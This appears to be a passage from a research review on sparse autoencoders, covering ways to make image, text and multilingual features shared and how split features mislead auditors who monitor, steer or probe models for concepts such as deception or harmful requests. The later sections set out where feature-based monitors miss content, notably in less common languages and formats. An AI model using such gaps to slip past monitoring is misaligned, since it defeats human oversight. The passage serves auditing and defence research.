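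If it were lower, researchers could next check whether the difference follows a pattern. A difference of 0.5 can arise because every image direction contains the same "image" component, which a few features for the medium could provide. Researchers could estimate this component from half of the concepts, subtract it from the other half and compare the directions again. Papadimitriou and colleagues' classifier results suggest that the component won't explain the whole difference, since a direction with a large "image" component should distinguish images from text well, and many of theirs did not.

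The pattern could also be a rotation. Peirone and colleagues map all text concepts into the space of image vectors with one learned rotation, which keeps the angles between concepts the same. Their method preserves most of the original model's performance, but they didn't measure whether the rotation maps each concept onto its own image direction. Such corrections may not work equally well on every dataset. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), adjusting CLIP's text vectors to fit images narrowed the gap between the average text and image vectors on three datasets but widened it slightly on a fourth. If no common correction worked for new concepts, separate features would accurately describe the model.

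The last step would be to check whether the text and image directions have the same effect. Dhimoïla and colleagues came close to this with FashionIQ, a collection of clothing photographs with descriptions of how one item differs from another. They added the vector of a description such as "is not red but blue" to a photograph's vector and searched for the item it described. For the small CLIP model, this raised the retrieval score from 0.567 with the photograph alone to 0.681. Text directions have roughly the intended effect on image vectors, but even a text direction at 60 degrees to the correct image direction would move the vector partly the right way. Comparing the text direction with an image-derived direction of the same length would show how much of the effect is missing. If the model has one direction for both media, the two should work equally well.

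## Can a dictionary be trained or matched so that sources share features?

Several training methods make images and text share more features. Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each source and match the features afterwards. The gains vary, and some methods reconstruct activations less accurately. Nearly all the evidence comes from joint embedding models, where captioned images supply millions of parallel inputs.

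### A penalty on separate features

Kaushik and colleagues train a TopK SAE on matching pairs and add a group-sparse loss. If zᵢ is the strength of feature i on a photograph and wᵢ is its strength on the caption, the loss for a dictionary of p features is

√(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + … + √(zₚ² + wₚ²)

Training minimizes the reconstruction errors of two paired inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, plus λ times a penalty. The penalty is the sum, over all features, of √(a² + b²), where a and b are the feature's strengths in the two inputs. Suppose "elephant" has strength 3 in both the photograph and the caption. If each activates its own elephant feature, the penalty is 3 + 3 = 6. If they share one feature, it is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2, so sharing lowers the penalty.

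The method also gives images and text separate offsets, so the features no longer have to represent the difference between the average image and the average text. During training, a random mask switches off the same features for a photograph and its caption before TopK selects the strongest. TopK then has the same remaining features to select from for both inputs, and features that would otherwise stay inactive may become useful.

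The table shows how accurately the features match photographs with class names, and music clips with names of genres and instruments.

| Task | Standard TopK SAE | Group-sparse loss | Group-sparse loss and mask | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 41.8% | 52.6% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
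| Music genres | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Musical instruments | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

With the mask, the method recovers about 71 per cent of the accuracy that the standard SAE loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18 per cent on ImageNet. It seems to connect broad concepts across images and text much better than fine ones, such as dog breeds. The method also uses separate offsets where the standard SAE has a single one, so some of the improvement may come from the offsets instead of the loss or the mask.

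Shared features are also easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize blond hair from CLIP vectors of celebrity photographs, then looked for the features whose directions contributed most to it. They named each feature after the word or phrase whose text vector was closest to its direction. The standard SAE's list included "cactus" and "heron", while the new method's list included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which correctly suggested that the classifier relied partly on gender.

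### Checking that shared features match in meaning

A penalty on separate features could also produce features that are active for both media but mean different things in each. Kaushik and colleagues check for this with their weighted average of image-text similarities, which they call the multimodal monosemanticity score. If aᵢ and bⱼ are a feature's strengths on image i and text j, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two according to a separate model, the formula is:

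score = Σ aᵢbⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢbⱼ

Suppose a feature is active on one text with strength 1 and on two images with strengths 2 and 1. If the similarities between the text and the images are 0.3 and 0.1, the score is (2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1)/3, or about 0.23.

Many more features had high scores with the group-sparse loss than without it, and the mask increased the number further. This is good evidence that the method does more than make features active on both media. But the score doesn't measure how evenly a feature is active across the two. A feature that is active on 500 photographs and one caption can score well if that caption happens to fit, so the score is most useful alongside the modality score.

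### A reward for similar feature strengths

Dhimoïla and colleagues' alignment method rewards similarity instead of penalizing separate features. For each matching pair, it computes the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths, then subtracts β times the average similarity from the training loss.

The weight β is hard to set because training can increase the similarity that the loss rewards without making the dictionary represent any shared concept. Suppose a photograph and its caption have no features in common, and each one's list of feature strengths has a Euclidean length of 5. If training adds a feature that has strength 5 on every input, the cosine similarity between the lists rises from 0 to 25/50, or 0.5. It rises just as much for mismatched pairs, but the loss doesn't include those. This is why large values of β led to useless features that were always active.

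Dhimoïla and colleagues tried weights for the reward from 0.000001 to 0.1 and kept the largest one that lowered explained variance by less than 0.05 compared with an SAE trained without the reward. At the weights they chose, around 0.0001, they found no features that were always active. However, this rule only limits the damage to reconstruction and doesn't test whether the shared features have the same meaning in images and text.

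The reward made training less repeatable on CLIP. The average distance between dictionaries trained with different random seeds rose from 0.15 to 0.22 with 4,096 features, and from 0.26 to 0.32 with 32,768. One might expect the reverse, since the reward favours some of the many dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well.

### When does a penalty merge two directions?

Lee, Kwon and colleagues calculated the effect of both loss terms in the simplest case, with one concept and an SAE that activates one feature per input. The cosine between the concept's image and text directions is ρ, which is between 0 and 1. The table gives the values for ρ = 0.5 and a concept of strength 1.

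| | One feature per direction | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, image and text together | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alignment reward | 0 | 0.75λ |
| Group-sparse penalty | 2λ | 1.22λ |

The merged feature points halfway between the two directions and has a strength of 0.866 on each input. The alignment reward here is the product of these strengths, 0.866² = 0.75, multiplied by the weight λ. Merging lowers the total loss only if 0.75λ is greater than the added error of 0.5, so λ has to exceed 2/3. For any ρ, the critical weight is

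λ* = 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Below this weight, the reward does not change the best dictionary, so the split remains. Above it, the two directions merge, and each input loses (1 − ρ)/2 of its energy, which is a quarter when ρ = 0.5. This threshold does not apply directly to Dhimoïla and colleagues' β, because they rescale the feature strengths before comparing them.

The group-sparse loss behaves similarly at first. Merging reduces the penalty by 0.78λ and adds 0.5 to the error, so it lowers the total loss when λ is above about 0.65. But above a second threshold, at λ of about 1.22, the penalty on even the merged feature is greater than its benefit, so the best dictionary leaves both inputs with no active features.

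The first threshold depends on ρ, so the same weight affects concepts differently. With ρ = 0.9, the alignment reward merges the directions at any weight above 0.11, and each input loses only 5 per cent of its energy. A weight of 0.2 would therefore merge a concept with ρ = 0.9 but leave one with ρ = 0.5 split. A weak reward helps least with the concepts that differ most between images and text, although merging the most similar directions first seems sensible.

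The calculation also leaves out a dictionary with a shared elephant feature plus one feature for "image" and one for "text". If two features can be active at once, this dictionary reconstructs both inputs exactly and gets the full alignment reward of 0.75λ. Any positive weight would then favour it over the split dictionary, so sharing need not reduce accuracy. Under the group-sparse loss, however, the two source features add 0.5λ each, which brings the dictionary's total penalty to 2.22λ, compared with 2λ for the split dictionary. At ρ = 0.5, the group-sparse loss therefore favours either the split or a merger that loses information, which may explain why it harms reconstruction more in practice.

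### Matching features after training

To avoid this trade-off, Lee, Kwon and colleagues train one SAE on images and another on text, with no loss term linking them. They then run matching image-text pairs through the two SAEs and correlate the activation of each image feature with that of each text feature. They use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation, then renumber the text features so that matched features have the same number. Every feature keeps its own direction, so reconstruction doesn't change.

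The matching with the highest total correlation doesn't always give the best individual matches. Suppose the image feature for elephants has a correlation of 0.7 with the text feature for elephants and 0.6 with the text feature for safaris, while the image feature for savannas has a correlation of 0.5 with the text feature for elephants and 0.3 with the one for safaris. Matching elephants with elephants and savannas with safaris gives a total of 1.0. The algorithm would instead match the elephant image feature with the safari text feature and the savanna image feature with the elephant text feature, because that gives a total of 1.1.

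The main comparison used the smallest CLIP model, 2.82 million captioned web images and 32 active features per input. The shared SAEs had 8,192 features and the separate ones had 4,096 each. The retrieval columns show how often the right caption or photograph from COCO ranked first. The last column is the squared reconstruction error on COCO.

| Method | Image to text | Text to image | ImageNet accuracy | Error |
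|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% | 0.090 |
| Shared SAE, alignment reward | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% | 0.091 |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% | 0.105 |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.089 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% | 0.089 |

Matching had more than twice the retrieval accuracy of every shared SAE and reconstructed the vectors slightly better. On ImageNet, the group-sparse loss did slightly better than matching. Both were far less accurate than the original vectors, which Dhimoïla and colleagues measured at 60 per cent. Lee, Kwon and colleagues describe adding only the extra loss term to a shared SAE, so their group-sparse baseline may lack the mask and separate offsets. That would put Kaushik and colleagues' method at a disadvantage.

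The advantage of matching depends on the setting. With 64 active features per input, the group-sparse loss had slightly higher image-to-text accuracy than matching (11.8 per cent, against 11.2) and much higher ImageNet accuracy (33.0 per cent, against 19.3). With the large OpenCLIP model, matching scored 27.4 per cent on image-to-text retrieval, barely above an ordinary shared SAE's 26.5, and 42.4 per cent on ImageNet, well below the shared SAE's 50.9. This may be because fine-grained classes are rare in web captions, which makes the correlations for their features unreliable. Halving the number of features for each medium may also reduce accuracy more when the shared SAE already works fairly well.

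A more direct test uses the 65 object categories from COCO's annotations and checks whether each method treats a category's best image feature and best text feature as the same feature:

| Method | Categories with the same feature |
|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 16 |
| Shared SAE, alignment reward | 18 |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 5 |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 29 |

Matching did best, but it still failed for more than half of the categories. The group-sparse result is surprising because the same loss gave the highest ImageNet accuracy. The features may together carry enough information to identify a class even though no single feature is the best one for it in both media. The category test is therefore more relevant than classification accuracy for someone who wants to look up one feature for elephants.

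Measuring by retrieval has the same weakness. In a single run, Lee, Kwon and colleagues replaced the Hungarian algorithm with orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which rotates the whole list of text feature strengths to fit the image feature strengths. Image-to-text retrieval accuracy rose from 18.7 to 25.5 per cent. But a rotation mixes many text features into each new one, so an image feature no longer has a single counterpart in text.

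### Choosing features one at a time

Matching pursuit changes how the SAE encodes an input but adds no loss term that rewards sharing features across sources. A standard encoder scores all features at once, while the SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, by Costa and colleagues, selects them one at a time. Each step selects the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the residual, the part of the activation not yet reconstructed, and subtracts that feature's contribution from the residual.

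Suppose a photograph's vector is 3 × "image" + 2 × "elephant", its caption's vector is 3 × "text" + 2 × "elephant", and the three directions are at right angles. The first step selects "image" for the photograph and "text" for the caption. Both residuals are then 2 × "elephant", so the second step selects the same feature for both. Costa and colleagues suggest that their method finds shared features this way. On CLIP, its features had modality scores that were much more evenly spread than those of standard SAEs, with many near the middle. They saw similar results for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

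However, the example works only because the dictionary has no feature for "elephant, in images". A feature that pointed in the same direction as the photograph's vector would have a dot product with it of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6, so the first step would choose it over "image". Matching pursuit therefore doesn't remove the incentive to learn combined features.

This may be why, without the alignment reward, the same type of SAE did worst in Dhimoïla and colleagues' comparison on CLIP. The comparison also tested retrieval after removing the single-modality features. With the smaller dictionaries, accuracy fell by 22 points for matching pursuit but only 5 for TopK, so matching pursuit's single-modality features carried much of the information that links images to text. Costa and colleagues count features, while these tests measure how much the features contribute, and the dictionaries also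 differ in size. The retrieval result is stronger evidence about whether shared features are useful, and it suggests that matching pursuit alone doesn't solve the problem.

The matching pursuit SAE also explained more of the variance in CLIP's vectors, 86 per cent compared with 78 per cent for TopK at about 20 active features. Users can add more steps after training, and each one reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. But encoding is slow, since 20 active features require at least 20 rounds of comparing the residual with the dictionary. The encoder also chooses features greedily, which means it never revises an early choice that turns out badly.

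### Using the regions of a picture

In a language model that accepts images, a feature may fail to match a text concept because it covers only scattered parts of an object. Liao and colleagues address this by grouping image patches into regions with a clustering algorithm, which starts with single patches and merges them step by step. Patches are more likely to end up in the same region if they are close together and the model's attention links them strongly.

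They then add two penalties to the loss of a TopK SAE. The first applies the group-sparse formula to the patches of a region instead of to an image and its caption. If one feature has strength 1 on all four patches of a region, the penalty is √4 = 2. If each patch activates a different feature at strength 1, the penalty is 4. This encourages a feature to cover the whole region. The second penalty squares each feature's total strength and adds up the squares. A feature with strength 1 in each of two regions gets (1 + 1)² = 4, while two features that each cover one region get 1² + 1² = 2. This encourages different regions to use different features.

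For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the overlap between features and regions at layer 15 rose from 0.516 to 0.594 (1 is a perfect fit), and the SAE still explained more than 99 per cent of the variance. The effect on sharing was smaller. The proportion of features with matching image and text themes rose by an average of 3.08 per cent across layers, and most features still had no matching theme.

This method's penalties apply only to image patches, so they need no parallel inputs. They affect text only indirectly, through the dictionary that both media share. They therefore don't prevent a feature from covering a neat region in pictures and an unrelated word in text. The feature for pugs and the word "umpire" came from this modified SAE.

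### Training on many languages

For language models, the simplest remedy is to train the dictionary on more languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compared two sets of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set was trained only on English Wikipedia, and the other on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. Both sets had the same architecture and settings, and each SAE was trained on about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language in the multilingual set.

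The study tested whether the features could control the language of a model's output. For each language, it subtracted the average feature strengths in the other languages from the average in that language, and added the difference while the model was writing. For example, a prompt might ask in German for a translation of an English sentence while the added difference steered the model towards French. With Gemma, multilingual SAEs produced the intended language more often than English-only ones and gave better translations and summaries. With Llama, the quality gains were smaller, and the two kinds of SAE produced the intended language about equally often.

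These results show that multilingual training gives better control over language, but not that it produces more shared concepts. Better features for French would be enough to explain the results. The study also measures "multilinguality" by how much the language vectors vary along a single common direction. Each vector is a difference from the other languages, so the vectors cannot all point the same way, and a high score may reflect one strong contrast between groups of languages.

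As with chats, more training text in other languages could even increase source splits, because training would then favor separate features more strongly. The obvious test would be to compare how sentences and their translations activate the two sets of SAEs, but the study did not do this.

Training on a mix of languages is different from training on paired translations. Bogdanov and Huang came close to using pairs by adding a loss term that rewarded similar features for solutions to the same math problem in six languages. Their mixed results suggest that it is easier to train features to activate at similar strengths across languages than to serve the same function.

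### What pairing requires

CLIP turns a photograph and its caption into one vector each, so it is clear which vectors to pair. A language model has an activation for every token, and a sentence and its translation usually differ in word order and number of tokens. Researchers would have to align words, average over each sentence or compare only a few positions. Averaging loses much of the detail about individual words, and the activation at a sentence's last token may contain little information about the sentence's content. Pairing is easier across scripts and document formats, since changing them leaves the words and their order the same.

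The pairs also have to cover the concepts of interest. In a collection of 2.82 million pairs, a concept that occurs in one of every 100,000 appears about 28 times, which leaves little data for matching its features. Kaushik and colleagues suggest applying their loss to a small number of pairs and training on reconstruction alone for the rest of the data. They expect this to help but haven't tested it, and it would not supply examples of rare concepts that the pairs lack.

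Even when pairs are plentiful, the two halves rarely match exactly. The captions of the baseball photographs, for example, don't mention the grass. If grass and the word "baseball" often occur together, a training penalty can favour one feature for both, and matching can pair the grass feature with the "baseball" feature. Lee, Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that matching may be less accurate when pairs are noisy or only loosely related. Dhimoïla and colleagues found no false sharing in their artificial data, but the two halves of each pair in that data contained exactly the same shared concepts, so the test could not detect this mistake.

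A better test would separate concepts that usually appear together. Researchers could show the SAE photographs of grass without baseball and indoor photographs of baseball players, and check which activate the feature that responds to "baseball" in text. They could do the same for languages by changing one word in a sentence and the corresponding word in its translation. If the shared feature activates for the concept but not for things that usually appear with it, the method has joined the right features.

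## What does a split dictionary hide from someone auditing a model?

People who audit a model with an SAE usually start by searching the feature labels for a concept such as deception, or by comparing features on two sets of examples. They then monitor these features, or strengthen or remove them to change the model's behavior. A source split can cause errors at each step, and an auditor who works in only one language or format may not notice any of them.

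When a dictionary splits deception into separate features by language, modality or format, one inactive deception feature doesn't show that deception is absent, because another may represent it in that input. Even without a split, finding a feature for a worrying concept is little evidence that the model acts on it. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that knowing about lies is different from lying.

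### What a label leaves out

Karne tested how well public labels remain accurate in other languages, using the same 300 sentences and model, Gemma 3 27B, as in his overlap measurements. The labels came from Neuronpedia and were written by Claude Sonnet.

He first selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Such a feature is unlikely to depend on one language, script or choice of words. A language model then sorted the labels, and Karne kept the two thirds that described content. Finally, he checked whether each feature was also active on other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which it was not:

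| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

As depth increased, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. An auditor who compared these layers only in English would choose layer 53, which is the worst of the four for Serbian.

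The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat exaggerated, because Karne selected features that were already active on another English version of the sentence. Comparing the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used in the selection. At layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic sentences 1.35 times as often as Latin ones (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). The ratio was almost the same with labels written by Gemini, and the features missed Cyrillic more often in every group of topics. At layer 16, there was no clear difference between the scripts.

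Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that models see most in training. English accounts for about 40 to 45 per cent of pages in a large web archive, Russian for 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. The miss rates rise in the same order, but three languages are too few to rule out other explanations.

Some of the misses are easy to recognize. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was inactive on the Cyrillic version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, and one labelled "mice" was inactive on a Cyrillic sentence about diabetic mice. Others are less clear. Karne read 60 of the missed sentences and judged that 92 per cent of the labels at least partly fitted their features' strongest examples, but only 58 per cent of the sentences at least partly contained the labelled concept. A feature labelled "historical events" was active on the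 English and Russian versions of a sentence about a photographer who died in hospital. In such cases the label describes only part of what activates the feature, so the feature being inactive on the Serbian version doesn't mean that the dictionary missed a historical event.

The miss rates also don't show that the model failed to represent the content, because, as Karne points out, a related, more general feature may be active instead. He measured features only at the last token, so a feature that was active on the Serbian word for "mice" but not at the last token would count as a miss. All the sentences come from news, travel and educational texts, and all the labels from one provider. Features in smaller Gemma models behaved similarly, but Karne did not test the labels on other model families.

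He suggests writing labels from examples in several languages and flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent inputs, but he tested neither as a way to improve labels. Adding other languages to the text collection might not be enough, because the strongest examples could still all be English. A labelling system would have to take examples from each source separately and publish the miss rates alongside the label. An auditor would find "mice; misses a third of Serbian Cyrillic examples" much more useful than "mice".

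### Naming image features with words

Kaushik and colleagues named the features behind their blond-hair classifier after the closest text vectors. This method can badly mislabel a feature that is active only on images, because its direction may not be close to any suitable text vector. If an image feature for blond hair has a cosine of 0.20 with "blond hair" and 0.21 with "cactus", the method will name it "cactus".

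With the standard SAE, the features that contributed most to the classifier included ones named "cactus" and "polar bear". Those names would give an auditor no hint that the classifier used gender as a cue, though the feature names from the group-sparse dictionary revealed it.

This is one classifier and a short list of names, so it doesn't show how often naming fails. The features called "cactus" and "polar bear" may still have represented hair or pale colours. An auditor could check this by looking at the photographs that activate them, even with a split dictionary. But an auditor who sees a label that is correct for English, rather than a name like "cactus", has no reason to look further.

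### Picking features by contrast

An auditor can also look for features that are more active on one set of examples than on another. If the two sets come from different sources, the feature with the largest difference may represent the source. Suppose all the harmful examples are chatbot requests and all the harmless ones are web pages. A feature for the chat template has strength 4 on every chat and 0 on every web page, while a feature for harm has strength 3 on harmful text and 0 on harmless text. The template feature therefore ranks first. If the auditor instead compares harmful chats with harmless chats, the template feature's difference falls to 0 and the harm feature's difference stays at 3.

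Differences in form can be easy to overlook. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for features that distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. One of the best was a feature for question marks, because the harmless examples included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team also found differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed these differences before the main experiments.

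Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), found a similar cue in classifiers for dangerous biology prompts. One feature was active on academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit, and the classifier treated it as evidence that a prompt was harmless. Such instructions occurred mostly in harmless prompts in the artificial training data. When the team added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, the classifier rated nearly all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless.

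A classifier trained on full activations made the same mistake, so the cue was in the data, not just in the dictionary. The SAE was useful because it let the team find the cue. Ordinary tests would have been misleading. Removing the feature and retraining the classifier made it worse on most of the artificial test sets, where the same correlation held, but made no difference on prompts written by people.

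#### Do "reasoning" features represent reasoning?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested the contrast method more systematically by comparing worked solutions and explanations with general web text. The two sets differ in style and format as well as in reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between the sets, measured in standard deviations.

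Ma and colleagues then took the words that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text that contained no reasoning. If the feature represented reasoning, this should have had little effect. Instead, 45 to 90 per cent of the features became more active. That range includes small effects, because they counted any statistically significant increase of at least 0.2 standard deviations under the most effective of several ways of inserting the words. In their main models, 23 to 66 per cent of features increased by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

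Gemini 3 Pro wrote counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. Some were texts without reasoning, meant to activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning, meant to turn it off. After up to ten rounds, the procedure classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal academic phrases.

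This test is demanding, because a few counterexamples can disqualify a feature that usually works. It shows that a large difference between two sets isn't enough to establish what a feature means. It doesn't show how often the features fail on ordinary text, or whether several of them together represent reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour a cue over the behaviour it accompanies. They write an activation as

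h = av + bg

Here v is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, which varies between examples and spreads over many directions. Suppose both parts have a typical length of 1, but g is spread over 100 directions, with a component of about 0.1 in each. If an L1 penalty lowers every strength by 0.2 and sets any below 0.2 to zero, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, or 64 per cent of its energy. By the theorem, the varied part keeps at most about 5 per cent.

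Their model assumes an ideal dictionary, and they prove a similar result for TopK. A chat template or document format could act as the same kind of cue, since it stays constant while the content varies. The sparsity penalty would then favour a feature for the format over features for the many ways a harmful request can differ from a harmless one.

#### Matching the two sets

The most direct remedy is to match the sets by source, so that each contains the same proportions of chats and web pages, or of English and Serbian. Calculating the difference within each source separately is better still. A feature that responds to harm in English but not in Serbian will have a large average difference across the two languages, and an auditor can see that it fails in Serbian only from the separate figures.

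Matching removes only the differences an auditor knows about. Inserting words, as Ma and colleagues did, can uncover others. An auditor could test for source cues in the same way, by adding template tokens or HTML tags to harmless text and checking whether the supposed harm feature activates. Smith and colleagues matched the formatting of their prompts but did not report how much this improved their results.

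### Monitoring with one feature

Once an auditor has chosen a feature, a good overall detection rate can hide a poor one in a less common source. Suppose the auditor tests the feature on 900 English and 100 Serbian Cyrillic passages that all contain the concept. At Karne's miss rates for layer 53, it would be active on about 834 of the English passages and 65 of the Serbian ones, which is about 90 per cent of all passages but only 65 per cent of the Serbian ones. The Serbian passages would make up a tenth of the test set but about a third of the misses.

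These rates come from sentences about ordinary topics, and features for harmful content could do better or worse. They also average over many features, and some of the misses in Karne's data were sentences that didn't contain the labelled concept. But the arithmetic applies to any monitor whose test set is mostly in one language. If only 10 of the 1,000 passages were Serbian, the overall rate would rise to 92 per cent, and the Serbian rate would still be 65 per cent.

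Karne's study shows that testing on parallel inputs reveals this problem. An auditor can take passages that activate the feature, translate or reformat them, and report the detection rate for each language or format. This shows where the monitor fails but doesn't fix it.

One possible fix is to monitor a group of features for the same concept and raise an alarm when any of them is active. Parallel inputs, such as passages and their translations, can help the auditor find the group. If one feature is active on an English passage and another is regularly active on its Serbian translation, the two may represent the same concept. The auditor would also have to check that the second feature is inactive on Serbian text without the concept, because a feature for Serbian itself would be active on every translation too.

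Larger groups of features produce more false alarms. If each of five features is wrongly active on 1 per cent of harmless passages, the group could raise false alarms on up to 5 per cent. An auditor could raise the activation thresholds, but would then miss more weaker examples. Smith and colleagues found that combining several features detected harmful requests much better than a single feature. They did not test groups of features that represent the same concept in different languages.

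A monitor's performance also depends on the format of the text. Bricken and colleagues found that feature classifiers worked well only if the data for the model, the SAE and the classifier either all included chat-template tags or all left them out. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the classifier's performance, so a monitor developed on plain text may do worse on real conversations even if the requests are the same.

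### Steering and removal

How a split affects the removal of a concept depends on the method. Suppose a concept has one feature for English and another for Serbian. If an auditor tries to remove the concept by setting the English feature's strength to zero, nothing changes on Serbian text, because that feature's strength there was already zero.

Removing the feature's direction from every activation has a wider effect. If the English and Serbian directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the English direction also removes a quarter of the Serbian direction's squared length, leaving three quarters. With a cosine of 0.9, only 19 per cent would remain. The auditor might see a partial effect in Serbian and conclude that the intervention should be stronger, when it actually needs to include a second feature.

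Steering has the same weakness. If the English and Serbian directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding the English direction with strength 2 moves a Serbian activation by only 1 along the Serbian direction. The rest of the change is perpendicular to that direction and may have side effects.

There is little direct evidence of what happens when someone changes one version of a split concept. In a similar test, Rajaram and colleagues failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens with text-derived vectors, but those vectors were differences between average activations, not SAE features. Absorption also suggests that a concept can survive the removal of its feature. Chanin and colleagues' "starts with S" feature was already inactive on "short", so setting it to zero would change nothing there.

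Fukasawa's *日本語追加学習は LLMの内部表現をロバストにするか* ("Does additional Japanese training make an LLM's internal representations robust?") compared two versions of Gemma 2 2B, one with extra training in Japanese, on a task of classifying Japanese community texts. Both were about equally accurate, but the version with extra training had more features specific to one category, and removing features harmed it less. The other version relied on fewer cues. This fits the idea that a model can make up for a missing feature when others carry similar information, although the features in this study were not versions of one concept from different sources.

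A proper test would use parallel English and Serbian prompts on which the model behaves the same way. Researchers would measure the behaviour in both languages after removing only the English feature, only the Serbian feature, and both. If removing each feature affected only its own language, and removing both affected both languages, the features would be separate versions of one concept. If removing either feature affected both languages equally, the split would matter little for control but would still matter for monitoring.

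A change in behaviour also doesn't confirm a feature's label. When Ma and colleagues strengthened each of three top-ranked "reasoning" features in Gemma 3 12B, the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent. The features clearly affected the answers, but an auditor could not conclude that they represented reasoning. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, but steering that works in one source is no evidence that a feature controls the concept in another.

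### Features compared with plain probes

Before relying on features, an auditor can check whether a linear probe works better. This is a linear classifier that uses the whole activation, so it doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides concepts. However, because it needs labelled examples, it can't discover a problem that nobody thought to label.

Smith and colleagues compared the two on harmful requests, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They added jailbreaks to some requests, which are pieces of text meant to make a model comply, such as instructions to play a role. They also turned some requests into harmless tasks, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used prompts from other collections, jailbreaks that were not in the training data, and new harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms.

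The plain probe's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, was above 0.99 even on the new prompts. No single SAE feature separated even the training examples well. Combinations of about 20 features did, but they performed distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chats closed only about half of the gap.

The SAE lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompts but by 0.048 on new kinds. Training the SAE on chats reduced the drop on new kinds to 0.039. An auditor who tested only familiar kinds of prompts would hardly have noticed the lost information.

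The team had expected the opposite result, because a probe with few features should have less chance to learn accidental cues. They suggest several explanations, including that harmful intent isn't a simple combination of concepts and that the dictionary lacks some important directions. A source split could have a similar effect, because if separate features represent harm in different kinds of jailbreak, a probe trained on some kinds will leave out the features needed for others. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it varied format and wording rather than language.

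In response to these and other results, the Google DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods without SAEs could match SAEs in several uses, including searching a dataset for accidental cues.

#### Disagreement over what the comparison tests

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a plain probe at this task. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. He thinks a fairer test would have people decide which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the report, replied that harmful intent is the kind of thing people want to detect. He would have accepted slightly worse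 performance, but thought such a large gap showed that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

Marks's objection is reasonable about dictionaries in general, but the test he prefers depends heavily on labels. If a person keeps a feature because its label is "violence", and that feature is much less reliable in Serbian, the classifier will be less reliable in Serbian as well. Karne's results are therefore a problem for this use of SAEs too.

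#### Tests across languages and formats

Some results favour SAE features over full activations when the language or format of the text changes. Bricken and colleagues tested their biology classifiers on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64. The classifier that used SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one that used full activations. The gap was smaller on the original prompts.

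This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that splits make features useless in other sources. A classifier can give weight only to features that were active in its training data, which means many of the features it relied on must also have been active in other languages or encodings. But the conditions were favourable, because the dictionary was trained on a large amount of biology data and the classifier could combine many features, using each one's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. The team presented the results as preliminary.

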